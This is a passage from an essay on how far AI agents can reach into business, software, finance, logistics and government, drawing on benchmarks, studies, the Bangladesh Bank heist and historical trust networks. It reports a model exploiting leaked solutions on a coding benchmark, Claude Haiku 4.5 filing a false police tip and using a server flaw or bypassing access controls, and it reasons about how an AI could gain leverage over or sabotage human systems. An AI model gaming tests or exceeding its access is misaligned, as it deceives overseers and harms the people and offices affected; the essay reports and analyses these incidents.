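Later models are clearly better at the parts of business that happen on a screen. On Vending-Bench 2, the average final balance rose from $7,524 with GPT-5.5 to $9,619 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $15,515 with GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs' trend line for the leading models rises by about $822 a month. It finds that the best models work steadily throughout the simulated year and get good prices by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers. Claudius, by contrast, often quoted prices in 2025 without doing any research. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, so the gains may extend to dealing with people who cheat, though a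 scripted supplier is probably easier to handle than a newsroom full of reporters.

AI agents have made only small, recent progress at finding real customers. Seven models made no money in the trial that Bottleneck Labs published in September 2026, while Fable made 11 sales in the Andon Labs trial that ended in early December. Fable had a proper payment system and a larger budget than the seven models, so the difference may not be due entirely to the model. Faisal reports that Andon Labs concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Judging by the advertising figures, that seems fair for small online services but much too generous for cafés.

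Part of the remaining gap may come from a lack of practice. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that performance on Andon Labs' simulated business test fell when Anthropic removed business-specific training. Developers can presumably restore and expand such training, and every copy of a model would then have it. But an agent would still have to find out what is in each café's kitchen.

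## How much of the digital world is undocumented?

Programmers have long complained that they can read all of somebody else's program and still not know how to change it safely. If they are right, an AI could have full access to the computers of a bank or a tax office and still lack some of the knowledge it needs to run them. This would be true even though software should be the easiest part of the world for a language model to understand, since an agent can open every file of a program, whereas Mona couldn't see the café's kitchen.

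### Naur's argument

Naur (1985) made the best-known version of this complaint in *Programming as Theory Building*. He argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they work, and that the program and its documents are by-products. He called this understanding a theory in Ryle's sense, meaning that people who have it can do the work and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

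Naur thought that such people's knowledge goes beyond the documents in three ways. They can explain which part of the world each part of the program corresponds to, and what the program leaves out. They can explain why each part is the way it is. When somebody asks for a change, they can see which existing feature it resembles, so they know where it belongs.

One of his two cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second team wanted to extend it, and the original team supplied the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. The second team's proposals repeatedly ignored features the compiler already had, and would have added patches that ruined its structure. The original team saw these problems instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without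 the original team's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and advised giving a new team the original problem to solve from scratch.

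Naur's compiler example is weaker evidence for this than he supposed. The documents discussed the neglected features at length, so the second team had the information but failed to see that it applied, and a better reader might have seen it. Naur also argued that programmers recognise similarities that no one can put into rules, but this is no more of an obstacle to neural networks than Denning's representation problem. The first kind of knowledge is harder to replace, because it connects the program to things outside it.

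### A fax number that isn't one

Suppose an electricity company keeps its customer records in a database from 1988 that has a field for fax numbers. In 2009 a clerk called Irena learns that one customer has a dialysis machine at home, so the company must not cut off her supply over an unpaid bill. The database has no field for this, and adding one would take eighteen months. Hardly anyone has a fax machine any more, so Irena types 999 in the fax field and tells her colleagues to do the same for similar customers. Each month a program prints a list of households due for disconnection, with their contact details. The clerks cross out everyone whose fax number is 999 and give the list to the engineers.

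Workarounds like this arise because the people who need a change usually can't make it, while a spare field is free and works the same day. But they leave both the documents and the code misleading. The manual describes an optional fax number. The code checks that the entry contains only digits and prints it beside the telephone number. Nothing in the program connects 999 with disconnection, because the clerks handle that step with a pen.

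Years later, the company asks an agent to modernise the system and send the list straight to the engineers. The agent finds 340 customers with an impossible fax number and deletes the entries as errors, and every test passes. A more cautious agent might translate the old program line by line and keep every 999, but the result would be just as bad, because nobody crosses out the names any more.

A very careful agent could avoid this. Typing errors don't produce the same three digits 340 times, and an agent that noticed the pattern could search the staff's emails for "999" or ask Irena. But as with the permit office, it will look only if it suspects that it is missing something.

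### Sixty-year-old systems

Workarounds are hard to count because the people who use them have little reason to report them. The age of the systems gives a rough idea of how long workarounds have had to accumulate. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 69 legacy systems (old systems still in use) and identified the 11 most in need of modernisation. According to its report *Information Technology* (2025), these 11 support work such as health care, tax processing and national security, and are between 23 and 60 years old. Five are over 50, so a programmer who was 25 when one went into service would now be over 75.

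Eight of the 11 systems use outdated programming languages. The Treasury's two systems, aged 59 and 51, run on assembly code and COBOL, a business language from about 1960, and GAO warns that fewer and fewer people can maintain them. Four of the 11 have hardware or software that no supplier supports. Commerce Department officials said they had no information about the hardware on which the Census Bureau runs one 30-year-old system.

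Replacing such systems takes a long time. In 2019 GAO made a similar list of ten systems, which together cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2023). By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them, and four of the other seven were on GAO's new list of 11. Only three of those 11 have complete modernisation plans, and the two at the Defense and Energy departments have none. The consultancy CGI reports that a bill introduced in April 2026 would make agencies list every legacy system they use, which suggests that some agencies don't have such a list.

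GAO scored the systems on factors such as age, language, cost and security, but not on how well anyone understands them. A 59-year-old system may have excellent documentation and a devoted team. The figures show that the conditions for the kind of program death Naur described are common in important places, but not how often it has happened.

### Developers working on their own code

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 developers who already had the theory of their programs (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and public, with 1.1 million lines of code on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long, and a simulated coin toss decided whether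 they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes, one of which was context that the developers had never written down. One developer explained that the team knew what data the code would handle, so they knew to keep a particular line for a "weird case of backwards compatibility". The model lacked this context, and the developer found it very hard to provide. Another developer compared the AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place, as Naur's second team did.

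The evidence for this cause consists of the developers' own remarks, and the trial can't separate it from the other four: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they were already fast at familiar work, the projects were very large, and the models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They found it more helpful on unfamiliar tasks, and one learned from it about a function in his own project that he hadn't known existed.

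The slowdown has probably ended. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, involving 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR calls the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

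METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and made them three times as fast. These may well be overestimates, given how wrong the developers in the first trial were about themselves. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

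Even a large gain wouldn't show that the models had acquired the unwritten context, because a developer working with an agent still remembers the odd line and can stop the agent from deleting it. Work that agents produce alone is more revealing. In March, METR (2026) reported that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three public projects reviewed 296 changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after criticism the way a human newcomer would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as evidence of a fundamental limit, but it does show that code can pass its tests and still fall short of what maintainers want.

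### Scores on private code

Public projects are a favourable case for a language model, which may have read them in training. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, also tests models on code they are unlikely to have seen. Its programming tasks, which can take a professional hours or days, include 731 from public projects and 276 from the private code of 18 start-ups. The first two rows below are early results from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The others are Scale's later scores, as copied in September 2026 by Morph, which sells services to developers of coding agents.

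| Model | Public code, % solved | Private code, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 43.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 |

Every model did worse on private code, though for Claude Opus 4.6 the difference could be due to chance. The newer models solve far more private tasks than the older ones solved public ones, so models can clearly overcome the difficulty of unfamiliar code. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the private tasks may be harder and some scores may include cheating. Morph cites a bug report that the test environments contained each project's full history, including the correct solution, and that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in about 20 of 100 tasks.

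None of these scores measures how agents cope with unwritten knowledge, because Scale tried to remove the need for it. Human experts added missing context to the task descriptions, but they didn't catch everything. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the public tasks, reports that engineers and AI agents judged about 30 per cent to be broken. In some of these, hidden tests enforced a requirement that the description left out and that nobody could reasonably have inferred. OpenAI explains that the tasks came from requests people wrote for one another, often settling the details in long exchanges.

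Frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks nevertheless rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Morph lists a score of 89.9 per cent that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least about two-thirds of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete answer would pass. In others, the model presumably guessed the missing requirement or had seen the solution.

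METR's tests of how long a task AI can handle also leave out most unwritten context. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the tasks are self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code. METR suggests comparing the models with a new employee or a freelancer. Public models are now very capable, and METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that they succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

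### What an agent can recover

There is a good case that Naur's "strictly impossible" is too strong. A running program is a complete record of what the computer does. If the manual and the code disagree, an agent can run a copy of the program to see which is right. It can also feed in thirty years of old data and compare the results with what the company actually did. For the electricity company, the comparison would show that some households appeared on the disconnection list month after month but the engineers never visited them. An agent that saw what those households had in common would find the 999.

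Much of the reasoning is on record too. Programmers often keep a history of every change, with its date, author and a short explanation. Requests, complaints and arguments survive in email and chat, and Irena's 2009 email to her colleagues may be among them. A human newcomer can read only a small part of this. In Naur's second example, a factory-monitoring system, the code alone was about 200,000 lines long. An agent could read all of it, along with the messages, without getting bored.

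But an agent can read all of a program without understanding it. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes a test in which agents must run code and follow it through many files to answer questions about complex programs. GPT-5.5 had the best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, at 45.4 per cent, even though the answers could be found this way. It is no longer among the best models, and developers have been reducing this sort of weakness quickly.

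The records also have gaps. Companies delete old logs, and people may have discussed the reason for a change only in conversation. The factory system's fault-finders relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help. Other teams had the documents and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders could easily solve. If the fault-finders never thought to write those answers down, an agent would also have had to ask them.

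### Intentions, exceptions and consequences

Code shows what a program does, but not whether anyone intended it. Suppose the electricity company's program rounds every bill up to the next penny. This could be a policy, a mistake, or part of a settlement with the regulator, and the program would run the same way in each case. If no message gives the reason and the programmer has died, the company's staff can't tell which it is, so an agent would be no worse off than they are. The agent's disadvantage is greatest when a program is still alive in Naur's sense, meaning that the people who understand it still work on it.

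Rarer exceptions are harder to recover. An agent could infer the rule about 999 from 340 customers, but it couldn't infer a rule that Irena has applied once. She might leave one name on the list because the customer has moved into a hospital and the flat is empty, but in the records this would look like a mistake.

The most important consequences of changing a program often occur outside the computer. An agent can test a change repeatedly on a copy of the program, but the copy has no customers, and the tests won't detect that a dialysis machine has stopped. The agent finds out when somebody complains, after the harm has happened. If the staff trust the agent, it can reduce this risk by asking them before each change, but staff who oppose it can keep quiet and let it make the mistake.

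This gives the people who run old systems some power over an AI that needs those systems to keep working, but much less protection against one that aims only to shut the systems down. GAO found that seven of the 11 systems in its report were running with known security weaknesses, and an intruder could use such a weakness without learning what the fax field was for.

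## How much of finance, logistics and the state can be reached through networks?

To get something useful out of a tax office, a bank or a port, an AI needs both working computers and people who accept the result. Networked reach is the set of systems an actor can observe or instruct through a computer network, and it has three levels.

An actor can see a system if it can read the system's records, such as a bank balance or a ship's position. It can instruct the system if the system accepts its orders as valid. It can make a result last if the result holds even when people try to undo it. The agent with the warehouse in Gdańsk can look up the owner in the land register and pay the rent online. But if the landlord changes the locks, the agent needs a judge to rule in its favour and an official to go to the building and get the door opened.

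The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet, or 76 per cent of the world's population. The share is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones. An AI trying to govern a very poor country would have trouble talking to most of its people, but most large companies and fortunes are in places where nearly everyone is online.

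### Finance

Large payments went electronic decades ago. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for big transfers between American banks, moves more than $4 trillion on an average working day. Swift, a bank-owned cooperative, carries payment messages among more than 11,000 institutions.

People now use cash mainly for small purchases. The European Central Bank's 2024 study of consumer payments found that people in the euro area used cash for 52 per cent of their in-person purchases, but for only 39 per cent of the value. In the United States, the Federal Reserve put cash at 14 per cent of consumer payments that year. The World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2025* reports that 79 per cent of adults have an account with a bank or similar provider, which leaves about 1.3 billion without one. The use of cash would hinder an agent in making some small purchases, but would hardly affect its ability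 to move millions of euros.

In finance, sending instructions is easier than getting information. Anyone can read market prices, but a bank shows an account's balance only to the customer, bank staff and the authorities. An agent with a single account can pay almost anybody while knowing very little about their finances.

A payment is final only if the institution that keeps the ledger accepts it. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The central bank knew what it owned and could still write a correctly formatted payment order, but the institutions that held the money had to refuse it. Bitcoin has no such institution, so nobody can simply reverse a transfer. However, the companies that issue the main dollar-backed tokens can freeze them, and anyone paying wages or rent in cryptocurrency has to find people willing to take it.

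### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016 thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment instructions through Swift in the name of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. The instructions were to pay out about $951 million from Bangladesh Bank's account there. They looked genuine because the thieves had got into Bangladesh Bank's own network. American prosecutors later charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who they said worked for the North Korean government.

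| Instructions | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about $850 million | The New York Fed did not pay |
| 1 | $20 million | The money reached Sri Lanka, and banks sent it back |
| 4 | $81 million | The money reached the Philippines, and most of it disappeared |

Luck played a large part in stopping the other transfers. According to Reuters' *How the New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber-heist* (2016), the Fed at first rejected all 35 instructions because they didn't name the intermediary banks. The thieves corrected and resent them, and five went through. The others set off an alarm because they contained the word "Jupiter". The thieves had chosen a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Makati, Metro Manila, and a shipping company with Jupiter in its name happened to be under sanctions over Iran. Staff then looked more closely and noticed that a central bank was apparently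 sending large sums to private individuals.

The $20 million was meant for a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but the payment instruction misspelled "Foundation" as "Fandation". Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked about the spelling, and a bank in Sri Lanka also found the amount suspiciously large.

Some of these obstacles would not stop a more careful thief. A language model wouldn't misspell "foundation", the format of a payment message is documented, and sanctions lists are public. The Sri Lankan bank's doubts are more reassuring, because they depended on familiarity with the payments it normally receives. An outsider might have guessed that $20 million would stand out, but not how large a payment the bank would accept without questioning it.

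Even after the New York Fed had paid, the thieves needed a lot of help from local people. Somebody had opened accounts at the Makati branch nine months earlier, using false identity papers and depositing $500 in each. The timing also helped, because the thieves struck on a Thursday night, just before Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend. By the time staff in Dhaka worked out what had happened, New York was closed for its own weekend, and the Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank asked for the money to be stopped, but the branch still released most of it on the Tuesday. In 2019, a Philippine court convicted the branch's manager, Maia Deguito, of money laundering.

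A money-transfer company then changed much of the money into pesos. Its owners told the Philippine Senate that they had delivered part of it in cash. Much of the money went into casinos, which the country's money-laundering law did not cover until 2017. Once gamblers had played with it, investigators struggled to trace it. A man who brought rich gamblers to the casinos later returned about $15 million.

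The holidays were easy to look up from anywhere, but the rest of the operation depended on people with papers, a branch, couriers or a seat at a card table. Any of them could have refused, kept the money or talked to the police. An AI could in principle hire such people, as the thieves evidently did, but it would have no better way of making them loyal.

The thieves got about 8.5 per cent of what they asked for. Even if they had got everything, they would have had to hide it, and a thief can't openly buy a shipping line or lend to a government. North Korea has territory where American courts can't have anyone arrested, but an AI would have that protection only if some state or group chose to shelter it. Swift has since made security standards compulsory for the banks that use it, so the same attempt would probably not get as far now.

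### Who is giving the instruction?

The thieves passed the identity checks in New York by posing as the central bank, and those in Makati by using false identities. An honest AI agent faces the same checks. When someone opens an account, an American bank generally has to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number. If the customer is a company, the bank usually has to identify a person who controls it and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. An AI agent has no date of birth, a problem Andon Labs' agents ran into when they tried to sign up for online services.

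Governments increasingly issue electronic identities that people can use remotely, like the Swedish BankID that Mona lacked. The European Union now requires its members to offer a digital wallet. As van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues (2026) explain in *eGovernment Benchmark 2026*, a report for the European Commission, the wallet can combine a national electronic identity with licences, diplomas and bank credentials, and both public and private services will be able to use it. If a wallet's owner lets an agent use it, the agent can do many things online that used to require a visit. But once people can easily prove who they are, more websites may ask for proof, and an agent acting alone would then be able to use fewer of them.

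Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have it, but AI systems generally don't, and a 2024 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies from granting it to AI. Under a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can still form a contract without human review, but it binds the people or firms that use the programs. Courts treat programs' mistakes in much the same way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

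The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, adopt rules that make it do whatever a piece of software decides, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement. Even if they did, the company would need a bank, and the bank would ask who controls it. Using a human front man would be simpler, but he could stop cooperating.

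Most payment companies' systems for AI agents have the agent act for a customer whom a bank has already checked. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy and on what terms, and the seller and the bank can verify the signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token that stands in for the customer's card number. In both systems, the customer can revoke the agent's authority.

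Coinbase's x402 system, also from 2025, requires less identification. A website lists a price, and a program pays it immediately in dollar-backed tokens, without opening an account or giving a name. Developers use it mainly for small payments for data and computing, which are what an AI agent needs most. An agent that held such tokens could keep buying these things without anyone showing identification. It would face identity checks again when it needed something from a bank, a landlord or a government.

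### Logistics

International rules require most large ships to broadcast their identity and position, which anyone can follow on a website. This tracking tends to fail for the ships people most want to find, because crews carrying sanctioned oil often turn off their transmitters or broadcast a false position.

Sending instructions is fairly easy too. A company can book space for a container online, and since January 2024 the International Maritime Organization has required ports to accept ships' arrival papers through a single electronic system. But the most important document, the bill of lading, is usually still on paper. Whoever holds it is entitled to collect the cargo, so a seller can keep it until the buyer's bank has paid. The Digital Container Shipping Association, a group of large container lines, estimated that about 5 per cent of bills of lading were electronic in 2024. Nine of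 the lines have promised to reach 100 per cent by 2030. English law, which governs a great deal of trade, didn't recognise possession of an electronic document until 2023, so before then only paper could reliably give its holder the right to the cargo. Many cargoes travel on simpler documents that nobody has to hand over, though, so less trade depends on paper than the 5 per cent figure suggests.

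Logistics differs from finance mainly in that someone or something has to move the goods after an instruction arrives. When the container ship *Ever Given* got stuck across the Suez Canal in March 2021, millions of people could see its exact location on a map and its owners could send messages to anyone, but freeing it took six days, with dredgers, tugs and a high tide. The canal authority then held the ship for another three months in a dispute over compensation. It could do this because it controlled the canal, even though the owners had a valid claim to the ship and customers were waiting for about 18,000 containers.

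People can also keep goods moving when the network fails. In June 2017 malware called NotPetya wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk and halted some of its port terminals. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, and that volumes had meanwhile fallen by only 20 per cent because staff did the work by hand. According to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the only surviving copy of one essential set of network data was on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it. An employee had to carry the data to Britain by plane.

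The NotPetya attack cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million, so an actor with no standing can do enormous damage through a network. But it gave the attackers no control over Maersk's containers. Maersk recovered partly because its staff still knew how to work without computers. Staff will be less able to do that at a port where machines do most of the lifting and nobody has practised working manually.

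### Public services

Governments have put much of their routine business online. These tasks, which the OECD's *Serving Citizens 2026* (2026) calls public administrative services, include registering a birth, getting a passport and applying for a permit. To measure how many can be done online in the European Union, van der Linden and colleagues sent test users to more than 14,000 government websites in November 2025. The users could complete 84.6 per cent of the administrative steps for citizens fully online, up from 79.4 per cent two years earlier, and 88.6 per cent of the steps for businesses. Health services did worst, and services tended to be worse for people applying from another country, as an agent based abroad would.

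A single step that requires an in-person visit can hold up every step after it. Suppose starting a firm takes ten steps, and each has an 88.6 per cent chance of being available online. If the offline steps were spread at random, about 30 per cent of firms could complete all ten online. Offline steps probably cluster in certain countries and services, so the true figure should be higher, but it will be well below 88.6 per cent.

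Worldwide figures are rougher. According to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026), the latest UN survey rates digital government as high or very high in 151 of 194 countries, up from 138 in 2024. The rating covers telecommunications and education as well as services. The United Nations' *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024) scored online services separately and put 83 of 193 countries in its middle or low groups. It describes its scores as comparisons between countries, not absolute measurements.

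These surveys cover what the state does for people who apply for something, with little on how it deals with people who resist. The only legal procedure in the European benchmark is starting a small claim. A claimant can often file the papers and sometimes attend the hearing from home, but if the loser won't pay, the court may have to send someone to take property away. The police similarly accept reports online but make arrests in person. Finance and logistics also depend on physical enforcement. Banks obey freezing orders, and ports hold or release ships as ordered, largely because officials could turn up if they didn't.

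Governments reserve some decisions for humans. In American missile silos, launch officers have to act together, and the order has to come from a president who has proved his identity with a code. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system for sending emergency messages to its nuclear forces until 2019. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The details of nuclear command systems are secret, so outsiders can't judge how well isolated any country's system is. People inside the chain of command rely on warnings and intelligence that arrive through networks, and false information could reach them that way even if no launch order could.

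Governments may hand more routine decisions to AI. The UN survey describes a shift towards administration in which AI systems coordinate work between offices and anticipate what people need, though Xinhua reports that it also states that officials must stay responsible for decisions. Europe had made little progress towards this by late 2025. Fewer than half of the government portals that van der Linden and colleagues examined offered AI-powered live help, and most of the chatbots could handle only basic questions. If AI systems come to process permits and benefits, an AI would be able to instruct part of the state from the inside, with the office's authority.

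### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police later found the tip labelled as spam in the site's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

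The model could see the site and send a message in the right form, but the message had no effect. This is weak evidence that the police would resist a serious attempt at deception, because the model wasn't trying to convince anyone. A detailed and plausible tip might have succeeded. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the police learned of the problem only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks after the tip arrived.

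Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or obtained data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic describes the effects as minimal. But an agent can submit a form that is open to any citizen, and an office that has to read every submission can lose a lot of time to false reports even if it never acts on one.

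### The strike on a school in Minab

An AI-enabled system has far more reach when a government backs it with its own forces. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's targeting system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

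*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The software reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. So it is unclear how much Claude contributed, and people may have made the decisive mistakes.

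If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, the people who planned the strike didn't know that the building was a school, which any parent in Minab could have told them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time to check an old record against the place it describes, even with many people working at once. The planners presumably did not want to hit a school, so better local knowledge would have changed what they did, but they were able to carry out the strike without it. An attacker who didn't care who was in the building would have needed to know even less, but would still have needed a military willing to carry out the strike.

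## Can trust and reputation be built through text alone?

Soldiers carry out an order because they recognise the office it came from, and a bank clerk makes a payment because the instruction appears to come from the customer. An AI that holds no office needs people to trust it for some other reason. Reading about people's relationships doesn't give it relationships of its own. Suppose an agent that needed help with a warehouse read every email in Gdańsk's city hall and worked out that the planning director does favours for an architect who once found her a flat. The agent would know who could help, but the director would still owe the favour to the architect.

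### Favours, news and norms

The sociologist James Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, gave a widely used account of what the architect has and the agent lacks. He treats social capital as a resource for action, like money or skill, except that it lies in the relations between people. It includes obligations, such as the favour the director owes; information channels, such as a friend who mentions that a building is about to come free; and norms that a group enforces on its members. An agent could build up obligations by being useful, and people might tell it things in return. Norms are harder, because they make members trustworthy partly through the threat of shame or exclusion, and it isn't obvious how a group would shame software.

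The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1985) argued in *Economic Action and Social Structure* that personal ties play a far larger part in modern business than economists had acknowledged. He thought that people mostly rely on knowing whom they are dealing with, whereas economists tended to explain honest dealing by clever contracts or a general morality. In his account, people prefer to rely on their own past dealings with a person, then on a report from someone they trust who has dealt with that person. They settle for a general reputation for honesty when they have nothing better. Information from their own dealings is easy to get, detailed and known to be accurate. A person who hopes for more business also has a reason to behave, and a long business relationship often turns into something like friendship.

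An AI can read about a supplier's general reputation in a minute, but it can only get a private report if someone is willing to give one, and it needs time to deal with the supplier itself. People deciding whether to trust the AI face the same limits.

Granovetter also pointed out that trust makes bigger betrayals possible. An embezzler first needs access to a firm's accounts, and confidence tricksters fake a relationship, sometimes for a long time, because a victim who trusts them will hand over more.

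### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders sent goods to agents in ports around the Mediterranean. An agent in Palermo could report a low price and keep the difference, and a merchant in Egypt would have found it hard to prove this in court. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, the economic historian Avner Greif (1989) used letters and contracts from the Cairo geniza, a synagogue storeroom, to argue that the traders formed a coalition. Members hired one another as agents, wrote to each other about how agents had behaved, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

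Suppose an agent can steal 100 dinars once, and honest work for the coalition pays him 20 dinars a year more than he could earn elsewhere. If only his victim drops him and another member hires him a year later, cheating brings in 100 dinars and costs him 20. If every member refuses to hire him, he loses 20 dinars a year for the rest of his career. He is then worse off for cheating if he has more than five years of work left, or somewhat longer if he values money now above money later. Greif (1993) uses game theory to model such a coalition in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*. In the model, the threat that every member will refuse to hire a cheat depends on news passing between the traders.

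Reason's *Trading on Reputation* describes a letter that shows how news of a trader's conduct spread. Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, had asked an associate in Egypt to pay two of his creditors there, but the associate didn't. The creditors wrote to people all over the Mediterranean, and Sumhun complained that their letters, "filled with condemnations", had reached everyone. He blamed the associate, which suggests that the system could also punish the wrong person.

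Historians disagree about how much the coalition explains. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They find that the traders also used courts, and that some had a looser network of trusted associates with no clear membership. Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders* that he had always noted the traders' use of courts and that his critics' claims about the evidence were wrong. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, written reputation still helped, but legal enforcement supported it.

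On either view, merchants kept overseas agents fairly honest, largely by letter. An AI that has to win trust in writing could similarly build a record with a few customers and let them tell others, as online sellers do with ratings. But the letters carried news among people who already had ties to one another, and a stranger could not have joined them just by writing well. The threat also worked because an agent had one name and couldn't easily get another. An AI agent that could open a new account after every fraud would have little to lose, so a sensible merchant would trust it less.

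### The Medici

Cosimo de' Medici's party took control of Florence in 1434. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) used tax records and the work of earlier historians to compare 215 elite families and examine what set the party apart from the oligarchs it defeated. The two sides had similar wealth. The median family had 20,874 florins in the Medici party and 21,053 among the oligarchs, compared with only 9,052 among families that took neither side. The two parties also didn't differ clearly in where their members lived. The Medici party had more newly risen families, but it also had plenty of old ones.

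The difference lay in how the families were connected. Padgett and Ansell mapped marriages, business partnerships, bank jobs, loans and friendships among 92 of them. Some of the Medici's supporters were tied to them through marriage and others through trade and patronage, and only the Medici bridged the gaps between these groups, which sociologists call structural holes. Granovetter (2005) explains that someone who provides the only route between separate networks controls what passes along it. The supporters could hardly act together without the Medici, and would have had trouble combining against them.

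Cosimo used this position quietly. He held public office only for short terms, rarely made speeches, and typically answered a passionate appeal with little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that". People brought him requests, and granting them tended to serve his interests. Because he said so little, others had to guess what he wanted and try to supply it.

Florentines wrote a great deal about this conflict, nearly always describing the Medici as champions of the new families against the old. Padgett and Ansell's figures show that this was largely wrong, so an AI trained on the political commentary of the time would have repeated the mistake. Tax returns and private letters are more accurate, and an AI could have read those too. But even a perfect map of the network would have done little to help an outsider join it in 1430. Joining required marriages, which the heads of both families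 arranged, and years of loans and favours. Cosimo doesn't seem to have planned the Medici party. It formed around him, and he realised what it could do only during a war with Milan.

If rival banks, ministries and newspapers all consulted the same AI model, it might come to stand between groups that seldom talk to one another, as a Florentine family could through marriage. But those institutions could switch to another model much more easily than a family could undo a marriage.

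### How Jia Tan took over XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free file-compression software that many Linux systems include. Its founder, Lasse Collin, maintained it without pay. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how he came to share control with someone using the name Jia Tan, probably a pseudonym.

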